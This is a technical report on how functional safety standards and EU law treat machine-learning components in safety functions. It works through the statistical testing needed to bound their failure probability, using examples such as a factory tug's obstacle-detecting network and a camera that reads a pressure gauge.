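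The second route is to show that the software is "proven in use". The developer needs records of how a specific version has performed under conditions close enough to the new ones, and those records must be good enough to reveal dangerous failures. The software must also have a clearly limited function. This route looks more promising for a network because it does not depend on explaining the weights. IEC 61508 also leaves some room for statistics about software. BSI's *BS IEC 61508 7 2000* (2000), the British edition of Part 7, contains an annex on a probabilistic approach to existing software, with a table of the operating history needed for each SIL. Part 3 lists probabilistic testing among its techniques.

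For the dial reader, however, relevant experience would accumulate slowly. Suppose 1,000 plants install it and each has one demand in ten years. Together they would have 100 demands a year, so collecting the roughly 1,700 failure-free demands needed to support the sensor's share with 95% confidence would take about 17 years. The cameras would also take millions of ordinary readings in that time, but nearly all of them would show the needle in its normal range, so they would be weak evidence about readings near the top of the dial. If the developers retrained the network after five years to cope with condensation, the new version would have no operating history of its own.

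The third route is for existing software whose developers did not follow the standard. An assessor examines the software's requirements, design, testing and analysis, and decides whether this evidence is as good as the standard would have produced. A well-documented conventional program may pass, but the developers of a neural network can supply plenty of test results and, as with DO-178C, no design that explains them.

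The plant could still treat the sensor's share as a limit on camera faults and the network's misreadings combined. With two cameras, the hardware uses about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ of the 1.75 × 10⁻³, which leaves about 1.3 × 10⁻³ for misreadings, or one in about 775 demands. This would be good engineering, because a burst caused by a misreading is as bad as any other. But it goes beyond the calculation the standard requires, and an assessor following the usual practice would still ask for evidence of systematic capability.

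### How different is aviation?

Aviation authorities also set numerical failure limits for systems but not for software. Their limit for catastrophic failure conditions, about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, is the same as the lowest figure that IEC 61508 allows for a single system. IEC's guide lists fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of the systems the standard is meant for, although aircraft makers follow separate rules.

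DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate, whereas IEC 61508 allows a developer who meets the requirements for a SIL to claim its numerical target. Neither standard requires anyone to measure the software's failure probability, though a buyer who sees "SIL 2" on a certificate could easily think that somebody has.

DO-178C mostly states objectives and lets developers propose methods, whereas IEC 61508 recommends particular techniques but lets developers argue for substitutes. Both allow service history as evidence, but only IEC 61508 has a table of how much history each grade needs.

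The best argument that IEC 61508 suits machine learning is that engineers can realistically test whether a network meets the standard's less demanding targets. A SIL 1 function that acts on demand may fail up to one time in ten, and a SIL 2 function up to one time in a hundred. Nuclear regulators already accept statistical testing of protection software for failure probabilities near 1 in 1,000, whereas nobody can test a network for long enough to establish 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. This advantage exists because many industrial functions need only modest risk reduction. It largely disappears for the tug, which brakes many times a day and has to meet an hourly limit.

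### The third edition

The 2010 edition is still in force, but IEC has almost finished its replacement. National committees voted on the draft of the software part between February and May 2025. The final vote on that part and on Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026. The catalogue entry for IEC (2026) still lists the software part as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

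The revision still uses numbers for hardware and qualitative grades for software, and explains more clearly how the SIL that a function needs differs from the systematic capability (SC) that an element achieves. It adopts a 2016 technical specification's rules on reusing existing software and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4. According to IEC, Part 7 has new explanations and examples of proven use. A separate annex covers "data driven systems". Its headings concern systems that engineers configure through parameters, such as a general-purpose controller adapted to one plant, so the name may mislead machine-learning engineers.

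The new edition contains few requirements for artificial intelligence and refers readers to other documents. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body's page for the draft of Part 1, states in a note that engineers can apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to hardware running any class of AI, including the class that the draft excludes from its scope. The dial reader's processor could therefore have a calculated failure probability and count towards a SIL even if no accepted method covered the network running on it.

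## How do standards based on IEC 61508 now treat machine learning?

IEC 61508 leaves most questions about machine learning to other documents. Those already published let engineers use a trained network in a safety function if they can justify it with a structured argument, but none sets a limit on how often the network may be wrong.

The most important document so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. Because it is a technical report, it offers information and contains no requirements for products to meet. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the text unchanged as an Indian standard.

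### Usage levels and technology classes

Engineers who follow TR 5469 rate each application on two scales. The usage level reflects how directly the AI affects the safety function. The examples in the table are hypothetical additions to the factory tug. (The letters have no connection with aviation's levels A to E.)

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tug |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | The network that detects obstacles and triggers the brake |
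| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens to maintenance staff |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates code for the brake controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that generates code for the dirty-lens report |
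| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that changes how often the tug meets people |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network on a separate computer that counts carts |

The technology class reflects how far engineers can assure the AI with known methods. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, nobody knows of suitable methods.

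A learned model can belong to Class I if it is simple enough for engineers to analyse and verify its parameters after training. Parts of the same component can also fall into different classes. The C++ libraries that do a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

TR 5469 bases its recommendations on both ratings. At usage levels A1 to C, engineers apply existing standards to Class I technology and add an "appropriate set of requirements" for Class II. TR 5469 offers no way to use Class III technology at these levels. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because isolation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function. The AI may continue learning in operation only at level D.

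The grid's entry for Class II has the same wording at every level from A1 to C, so a network that triggers a brake and one that plans routes get the same recommendation. Engineers have to work out for themselves how much stricter to be with the braking network.

### Classifying the tug

One of TR 5469's worked examples is very similar to the tug. A mobile robot carries materials around a warehouse. A network turns its camera images into depth images, which give the distance to whatever appears at each pixel. Conventional code builds a three-dimensional view from these distances and stops the motor if something is too close. The network's rating is A1, Class II. In another example, a camera network that helps a car decide when to brake gets the same rating, so the tug's network would also be A1, Class II.

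This rating is easier to defend for the warehouse robot than for the tug. A tester can check a distance against a laser measurement, and existing standards for person-detecting sensors break detection into measurements with stated tolerances. The tug's network gives a single score for "obstacle", which no instrument can check independently. The tug's makers could reduce this problem by training a network to estimate distances and leaving the braking decision to ordinary code.

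The reasoning behind the Class II rating is also weak. Class II requires the additional methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction. The car example works through only one desired property in detail, how to specify the data, and the robot example does the same for how to verify the network. Neither shows that the available methods are strong enough for any particular SIL. If the methods are too weak for the tug's SIL 2 braking function, its network is Class III.

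### Properties and mitigations

TR 5469 divides building and running an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from data and human knowledge, and producing outputs. For each stage, engineers list the properties they want, choose methods to achieve them and set acceptance criteria. They then combine the results in an overall argument, often an assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough).

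The properties and risk factors include the degree of automation, how well people can understand the model, the complexity of its surroundings, its resistance to malicious inputs, the reliability of its hardware and the maturity of the technology. Changes in the surroundings get particular attention. Data drift occurs when the inputs come to differ from the training data, for example because the factory installs new lamps. Concept drift occurs when the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if the owner makes the tug faster, it may have to brake for an object at a distance that used to be safe.

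TR 5469 links the test data to the hazard analysis through four questions. For the danger that the tug runs over someone lying on the floor, they would be:

- Do the data include people lying on the floor?
- Do they cover the reasonable variations, such as different clothing, postures and lighting?
- Are there enough images, and are they diverse enough?
- Does the network's answer stay the same when the image changes in ways that should not matter?

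Training also makes this kind of testing harder, because all the training examples influence the same weights. In conventional software, engineers usually design safeguards that do not interfere with each other, so they can verify each one separately. But if the tug's developers add images of black pallets, the retrained network may respond differently to people on the floor, so the team has to repeat the tests for that danger too.

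The mitigations include training methods that make a network less sensitive to noise, removing parts of the network that contribute little, and protecting the training data from tampering. Others add safeguards to the surrounding system, such as monitors for unfamiliar inputs, several networks trained differently, and conventional functions that limit what the AI can do. According to TR 5469, a system that tolerates the AI's failures is preferable to one that relies only on improving the AI. If a conventional channel took over the tug's emergency braking, the camera network could drop from usage level A1 to C.

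An annex goes through IEC 61508's software techniques and comments on how each applies to AI. It lists many as "applicable", but several of the most important apply in full only to the surrounding code. Engineers can apply coding standards to the libraries that run a network, for example, but applying them to the model is very hard. Some techniques need a new interpretation, such as a limit on the number of lines in a program, which becomes a limit on the number of nodes or connections in a network.

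### From advice to requirements: TS 22440

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, which a technical report cannot. Part 1 sets out the requirements, Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. BSI describes a joint working group of experts from the AI and functional safety committees. The original proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, explains that industries find safety-critical AI difficult to adopt because existing general standards do not cover it comprehensively.

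Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the subjects of Part 1's requirements as terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. This scope does not mention failure-rate targets. Engineers are to use Part 1 with an applicable functional safety standard, so the tug's braking function would still need a SIL, and its conventional software would still need a systematic capability.

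The main change is therefore that Part 1 can make mandatory what is only advice in TR 5469. For example, a team can ignore the advice on drift in TR 5469 without breaking any rule, but if Part 1 requires an analysis of drift, the team must do one to claim compliance.

Manufacturers should not yet plan around the details of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and a technical specification normally needs another vote after that stage.

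### Road vehicles, rail and machinery

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that carmakers combine three documents. ISO 26262, the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508, covers random hardware faults and systematic faults. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, in which everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as a camera that cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI and draws on TR 5469. Voting on the final draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ended in October 2024.

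Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers begin with a safety argument and a set of AI safety requirements, then manage the data and develop the model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources of those requirements, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of its inputs, and weaknesses that appear in operation.

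Road vehicles come closest to having numerical targets for learned functions. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 permits both qualitative and quantitative limits on the remaining risk, but strongly promotes quantitative ones. The standard does not set the limit, so developers choose their own and can then derive test targets from it.

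The rail industry is more cautious. In April 2026 the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, its standard for railway software, and the comment period closed on 26 June. The draft, part of which appears in iTeh's *Railway Applications*, adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. It describes four challenges for machine learning in safety functions: getting complete and accurate training data, verifying software whose structure people cannot analyse, checking that it has learned the correct function, and handling adversarial attacks and the lack of causal reasoning. Its drafters are not yet confident that techniques now available or under development can solve these problems.

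Most of the new guidance concerns tools instead. The draft explains that the standard's table of architecture techniques, which includes an entry on AI, does not directly apply to support tools. A railway supplier could therefore use AI to draft test cases, as long as the supplier follows the standard's rules for tools.

For machinery, IEC 62061 applies the principles of IEC 61508 and sets SIL limits for complete safety functions. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) states that the standards for machinery, rail and the process industry are as rigid about AI as IEC 61508. That judgement relies on IEC 61508's entry on AI for fault correction, which does not cover obstacle detection. According to TR 5469, the entry is under review.

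| Field | Main documents | Numerical target for the learned part |
|---|---|---|
| General industry | IEC 61508, TR 5469 | None, though the whole function has a SIL limit |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | No fixed value, but developers can set one under ISO 21448 |
| Rail | EN 50716 and its draft amendment | None |
| Machinery | IEC 62061 | None, though the whole function has a SIL limit |

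### What EU law requires, and from when

Machinery sold in the EU must also comply with the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, reports that a correction to the regulation moved its start date from 14 to 20 January 2027.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Machines with self-evolving control systems must also stay within their defined task and movement space, keep records of safety-related decisions for a year, and allow people to correct them at any time. This wording clearly covers a system that keeps learning in service. It is less clear whether it covers a frozen network like the tug's, so the manufacturer would be wise to settle this early.

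The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, but the EU amended it with the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. It moves machinery into a group of products with their own sector rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. In principle, a manufacturer will not need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

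However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. According to a briefing by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), these requirements must reflect the AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems.

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date when the rules start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products. They apply to other high-risk uses, which the Act lists separately, from 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for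 high-risk AI, on quality management. Makers of learned safety components may therefore have to comply with the Machinery Regulation before its AI-specific requirements exist.

### How much evidence is enough?

If the tug's developers follow all of TR 5469's advice, they will list the properties, link the test data to the hazards and write an assurance case. If that case reports that the network missed 12 obstacles in 20,000 test images, the assessor still has to decide whether that is good enough. In its warehouse example, TR 5469 lists test plans, "predetermined stopping criteria" and an analysis of possible process failures as the means of determining when verification is complete. It does not specify the stopping criteria, so two assessors could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions.

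*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, shows how a structured argument can narrow the disagreement. It proposes replacing the tables that prescribe techniques for each SIL with a general argument. Developers would have to support two claims: that they have reduced the probability of failure sufficiently, and that they have determined the remaining probability correctly. A reviewer can then challenge the tug's design and its test statistics separately, though somebody still has to decide what probability of failure is acceptable.

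Defenders of general documents can reply that sector standards should set the thresholds, because a miss by a slow tug has very different consequences from a miss by an express train. TR 5469 is consistent with this view, since it advises engineers to derive the size of the test set from target failure rates and confidence levels, and to make their acceptance criteria fit wider principles such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

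The reply is reasonable, but the sector documents have not done this work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done so for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under certain conditions while a driver stays ready to take over. The rail amendment sets no threshold either, and the Commission still has to write the AI requirements for machinery.

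The tug's makers can start from one number, the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for the whole braking function. A standard for industrial trucks could build on this limit by specifying what share of it the network may use, how confident the developers must be that the network stays within that share, and when test images count as independent.

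## Can the failure probability of an ML component be measured well enough?

Engineers can measure the failure probability of an ML component well enough for some functions that act rarely and need only SIL 1 or SIL 2, provided they can stage realistic demands and recognise every wrong answer. They cannot measure it well enough to show that a component meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Both conclusions follow from one short calculation, but it is harder to show that the calculation's assumptions hold for a learned component.

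### Testing without a failure

The network that reads a pressure gauge through a camera may fail on at most 1.75 × 10⁻³ of demands if the sensor's share of the SIL 2 budget has to cover misreadings. To test it, a team connects the gauge to a rig, repeatedly raises the pressure past the danger point, and checks the network's reading each time.

Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of demands, independently each time. The chance that it gets n demands in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team looks for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

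(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. For a bound of 1.75 × 10⁻³, the team needs 2.996/0.00175, or about 1,712 demands without a failure. At five minutes each, these take about 143 hours. If faults in the camera hardware account for a quarter of the 1.75 × 10⁻³, the team needs about 2,300 demands.

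If the network gets one of the 1,712 demands wrong, the bound rises to about 2.8 × 10⁻³ and the network fails the test. To meet the target despite one failure, the team needs about 2,711 demands in total. The team should decide before testing whether to allow 999 more demands after a single failure, because that option raises a network's chance of passing from 5% to 7.6% if its failure probability is exactly at the limit.

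The test can also reject networks that meet the limit. A network that fails on 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, well within the limit, has only a 42% chance of completing 1,712 demands without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure probability would have to be about 1/28 of the limit.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the corresponding figures for the SIL limits. These figures are for 95% confidence; 99% confidence requires about 50% more testing.

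| SIL | Demands without failure | Hours without failure, for continuous functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million |

Ladkin and Littlewood think such demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few adequate ones. Daniels and Tudor point out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, where it takes longest, but also states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

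For a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the same calculation gives 3 billion hours. One system would have to run for about 342,000 years without a failure, or a thousand systems for 342 years.

### How a repeatable network can have a failure probability

Like the tug's encounters with black pallets, the images that a frozen network misreads arrive by chance, so even a network with repeatable outputs has a failure probability. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes this as a sum over all possible inputs x:

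P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

Here w(x) is 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs in service. Training determines w, and the plant and its surroundings determine P.

The engineers don't know which image will come next or what the sum is, and testing reduces only the second uncertainty. The "95%" in the test is a level of confidence about the sum, which is a fixed number. Perfectly repeatable network outputs would not reduce the uncertainty about that number.

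If the network's outputs were random, for example because rounding varied from run to run, it might misread a borderline image three times in ten, and w for that image would be 0.3. Removing the variation would make w either 0 or 1, which could raise or lower the overall failure probability. Repeating the trial on that image would then give no new evidence, so 1,712 runs would count as one trial.

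### The case against testing to 10⁻⁹

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the classic argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

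Butler and Finelli then considered whether testers could extrapolate instead. A reliability growth model projects how the failure rate will fall as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

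They found an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they receive inputs in operation. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 1.3 years. The same applies to the gauge reader, because the plant produces a real demand once in ten years but a rig can produce one every five minutes. Testing a flight-control system that processes ten inputs a second can't be shortened this way.

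Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why debugging brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures gives confidence that it has not.

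Something similar probably happens when developers retrain a network on its mistakes. They soon collect images of common pallets, while a rare object may not appear in the data for years.

Littlewood and Strigini considered the 10⁻⁹ requirement reasonable for a large fleet, but concluded that nobody could validate complex software to that level before it enters service.

Readers have often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on how low a failure probability can be validated, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reject this because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that judges the answers. Where the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini would rather people openly decide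 to accept more risk than stretch a technical argument too far.

Another response is to require less reliability from the software. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot give a low enough bound on failure probability for avionics. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's summary, Bishop instead limits the expected number of accidents by accounting for safeguards outside the software and repairs made after failures in service.

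### Starting from a prior belief

The zero-failure calculation does not use anything the engineers knew before the test. It shows only that a network whose failure probability exceeds the limit would rarely pass the test without a failure. To estimate the probability that this network meets the limit, an assessor also needs a prior, which is a probability assigned before seeing the results.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version from Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required limit p. Many detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the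 method uses the least favourable one. It places the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the gauge reader's developers aimed for 1.75 × 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, ten times better than the limit. The number of clean demands needed for 95% confidence then depends heavily on θ:

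| Prior confidence that the network meets the goal | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 474 |
| 50% | 1,868 |
| 10% | 3,262 |

The classical method requires 1,712 test demands. The conservative method requires fewer only if the assessor starts with at least 56% confidence, and it requires none if the assessor starts with 95%.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method needs 275 million miles without a death to show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The conservative method needs 69 million if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%.

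Strong prior belief also makes a failure add more to the required testing. Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence in the gauge reader assumes only one more thing, that no such network fails on fewer than one demand in a million. A single failure then raises the required number of demands from 474 to about 4,700, because the least favourable belief is now that a good network almost never fails, which makes a failure strong evidence that this one is not good.

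*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends this analysis to classifiers that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the assessor counts both kinds of error together, enough failure-free results will restore confidence after a failure. But no number of failure-free results will restore it when the assessor separates the two kinds and cannot rule out that a good classifier practically never makes one of them. A cautious assessor can therefore reach an optimistic conclusion from a log that records failures without their type.

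θ is hard to justify for a learned component. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems without machine learning could support 90% confidence, because engineers can verify them conventionally. Nobody has a comparable record of how often carefully trained gauge readers meet their goals. Salako and Muhammad recommend interviewing experts in a structured way and checking how much the answer changes with θ, but experts can all make the same mistake. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) asks how regulators should treat the expensive analyses behind very low accident probabilities, since they so often prove wrong. The conservative formula is most useful for showing how much of a claim comes from the test and how much from the assessor's judgement.

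### What a clean record takes for granted

Ladkin and Littlewood list conditions for using these calculations. One is that the software's output must depend only on its current input. Many conventional programs fail this condition because they carry over data from earlier runs. A frozen network that processes one image at a time can meet it, provided the surrounding code stores nothing that affects the output. The remaining conditions are harder for a learned component to satisfy.

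Test inputs must occur with the same frequencies as inputs in service, because a failure-free record doesn't show how a program will behave in conditions that never arose, as with the program that failed on 29 February. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the frequencies be identical, not just similar.

For a network, the effect of a mismatch has a simple limit. Let d be the largest difference between the probability of any set of images in the test and its probability in service. Then

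failure probability in service ≤ failure probability in the test + d

If condensation never forms on the gauge in the test rig but covers it on 1% of real demands, d is at least 0.01, nearly six times the sensor's share. Running more demands on the same rig tightens the bound on the first term but does not change d.

Engineers can test a known condition separately. After 300 demands with fogged glass and no failures, the bound on the failure probability in that condition is 1%. If the glass fogs on 1% of demands, fogging adds at most 10⁻⁴ to the total. Levy and Perl propose budgeting for glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise in this way, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs. The method needs reliable frequencies, and it cannot include a condition nobody has thought of.

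The trials must also be independent, and neighbouring video frames are not. If the 1,712 images come from only 100 pressure rises, and every image within a rise succeeds or fails together, the team has 100 independent trials and a bound of 3%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that failures cluster because inputs change gradually, so once they enter a region where the software fails, they tend to stay there for a while.

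Successes cluster for the same reason. Salako and Muhammad calculated that when an assessor has some doubt that test results are independent, the assessor's confidence first rises as successes accumulate, then falls towards zero. This happens because a very long run without failures becomes better evidence of unusually easy conditions than of a good classifier. The gauge team can reduce the problem by randomly choosing the lighting, camera position and state of the glass for each pressure rise.

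A third condition is that somebody notices every failure. On the rig, an electronic pressure sensor gives the right answer for each reading, but the tug's team has only human labels. The labellers and the network are likely to miss the same hard cases, and if both miss a dark pallet, the team counts a success. Such mistakes in only 0.2% of trials would exceed the gauge reader's whole allowance.

Failures are also hard to count from service records. When an automatic brake stops a vehicle and no collision occurs, the log does not show whether the vehicle would have hit anything without braking. Salako and Muhammad describe using recorded data to simulate what would have happened, but the failure count then depends on the simulation.

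Finally, the network must stay the same. Zhao and colleagues considered a new version of the car whose predecessor had driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no extra miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original requirement because the assessor's strong belief in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. Retesting is easier for the gauge team, which can retrain the network to cope with condensation and repeat the whole test in another 143 hours.

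### From errors per image to failures per hour

Developers usually report how often a network is wrong about an image, while a safety target limits dangerous failures per demand or per hour. Butler and Finelli convert between the two by assuming that every wrong output is a system failure. At ten inputs a second, a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight allows a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. This conversion is too strict for a system that can tolerate an occasional wrong output.

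Suppose the factory tug's camera takes ten images of each obstacle while there is still time to stop, and the network misses the obstacle in 1% of images. The tug brakes if the network detects an obstacle in any of the ten. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing an obstacle in all ten images is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At ten obstacles an hour, that gives 10⁻¹⁹ dangerous failures per hour. But the network would also miss 1% of images if one obstacle in 100 were a black pallet that it missed in every image, and it detected the other 99 in every image. The tug would then hit a pallet every ten hours on average.

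Pai's method for deriving model requirements from a safety target runs into this problem. The example is an aircraft system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs while taxiing. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign on 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The network examines 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. With independent misses of probability m, the probability of failure is

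P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This stays within the target as long as m is below about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. To check that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 of the true one, with 99.9% confidence, a team needs at least 26,393 independent images.

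Those numbers are achievable, and the derivation gives developers a reason for a particular accuracy target, which they rarely have. Pai acknowledges that engineers cannot use the formula to verify the finished component, because successive images are correlated, but argues that the requirements are still sound because random misses fall between ideal behaviour and the worst case.

That argument does not justify the requirement on individual images. A network could miss the sign in all 12 images on one taxi run in 100, when the sun is behind the sign, and in 9% of images on the other runs. Its overall miss rate would be just under 10%, which meets the requirement, but it would fail on at least 1% of taxi operations, 50 times the target.

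Pai's separate requirement for the whole component limits missed signs per taxi operation and would exclude this network. But under the zero-failure rule, showing that a component meets that requirement takes about 15,000 independent taxi runs past a sign without a miss. The aircraft would have to make those runs at different airports and in different weather, even though the warning is only a backup for the pilot and the assessment classes its failure condition as minor.

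### Statistical certificates

Levy and Perl propose a way to certify that a network meets much stricter limits on failure probability. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then takes correctly classified images, makes many slightly altered versions of each, and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer on each version. If those scores follow a normal distribution, sometimes after a mathematical transformation, the developer can estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest without observing such a failure. Finally, the developer averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

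On small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. They are useful for measuring robustness but far too coarse to support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹. They also depend on the extreme tail of a fitted curve, where developers have the least data.

The worked example is a proof of concept for an emergency braking camera with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, not a test of a deployed system. Because the method starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, the calculation leaves out any obstacle that the network always misses. The result is also a probability per altered image, which the developer would still have to convert into failures per hour.

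Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, the same kind of bound that Pai uses. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it comes to

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

Processing about 2.3 × 10^18 images at a million per second would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure rule needs only 4.6 billion images for the same confidence, but they would have to be independent, correctly labelled and collected in service.

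## Can the system around an ML component carry part of the safety burden?

The surrounding system can carry most of the safety burden for an ML component if a conventional part can recognise danger and respond to it without the component's help. It can carry much less if one neural network is checked only by another, because the two may make the same mistakes. So far, European guidance gives designers little formal credit in either case.

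### A monitor with a simpler controller behind it

In a design called run-time assurance, an ML component controls the system most of the time. A conventional monitor checks whether the component's commands are safe and, if they are not, hands control to a simple fallback controller. The standards body ASTM has published F3269 (2021), a standard practice for this design in aircraft.

Suppose a network steers the factory tug and sets its speed, up to a mechanical limit of 3 metres per second. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, and a few lines of ordinary code compare it with the distance the tug needs to stop. If the brake slows the tug by 1.5 metres per second every second, braking takes 3²/(2 × 1.5) = 3 metres. The brake needs 0.2 seconds to respond, which adds 0.6 metres. The monitor checks every 0.05 seconds, so the tug may travel another 0.15 metres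 before the next check, and the laser may be wrong by 0.25 metres. For a stationary object, the monitor must therefore take over at a measured distance of

3 + 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 4 metres

whatever the network is commanding at the time.

In general, the monitor must switch to the fallback controller while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Let R be the set of states from which it can do so. At each check, the monitor must establish that no command the network could give before the next check would take the system out of R.

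The laser must also detect everything the tug could hit. If it scans 20 centimetres above the floor, it will miss an arm lying on the floor and a load that sticks out from a shelf at head height. The laser, monitor and brake need the evidence that SIL 2 requires. The network must not be able to block them, for example by using up shared processor time.

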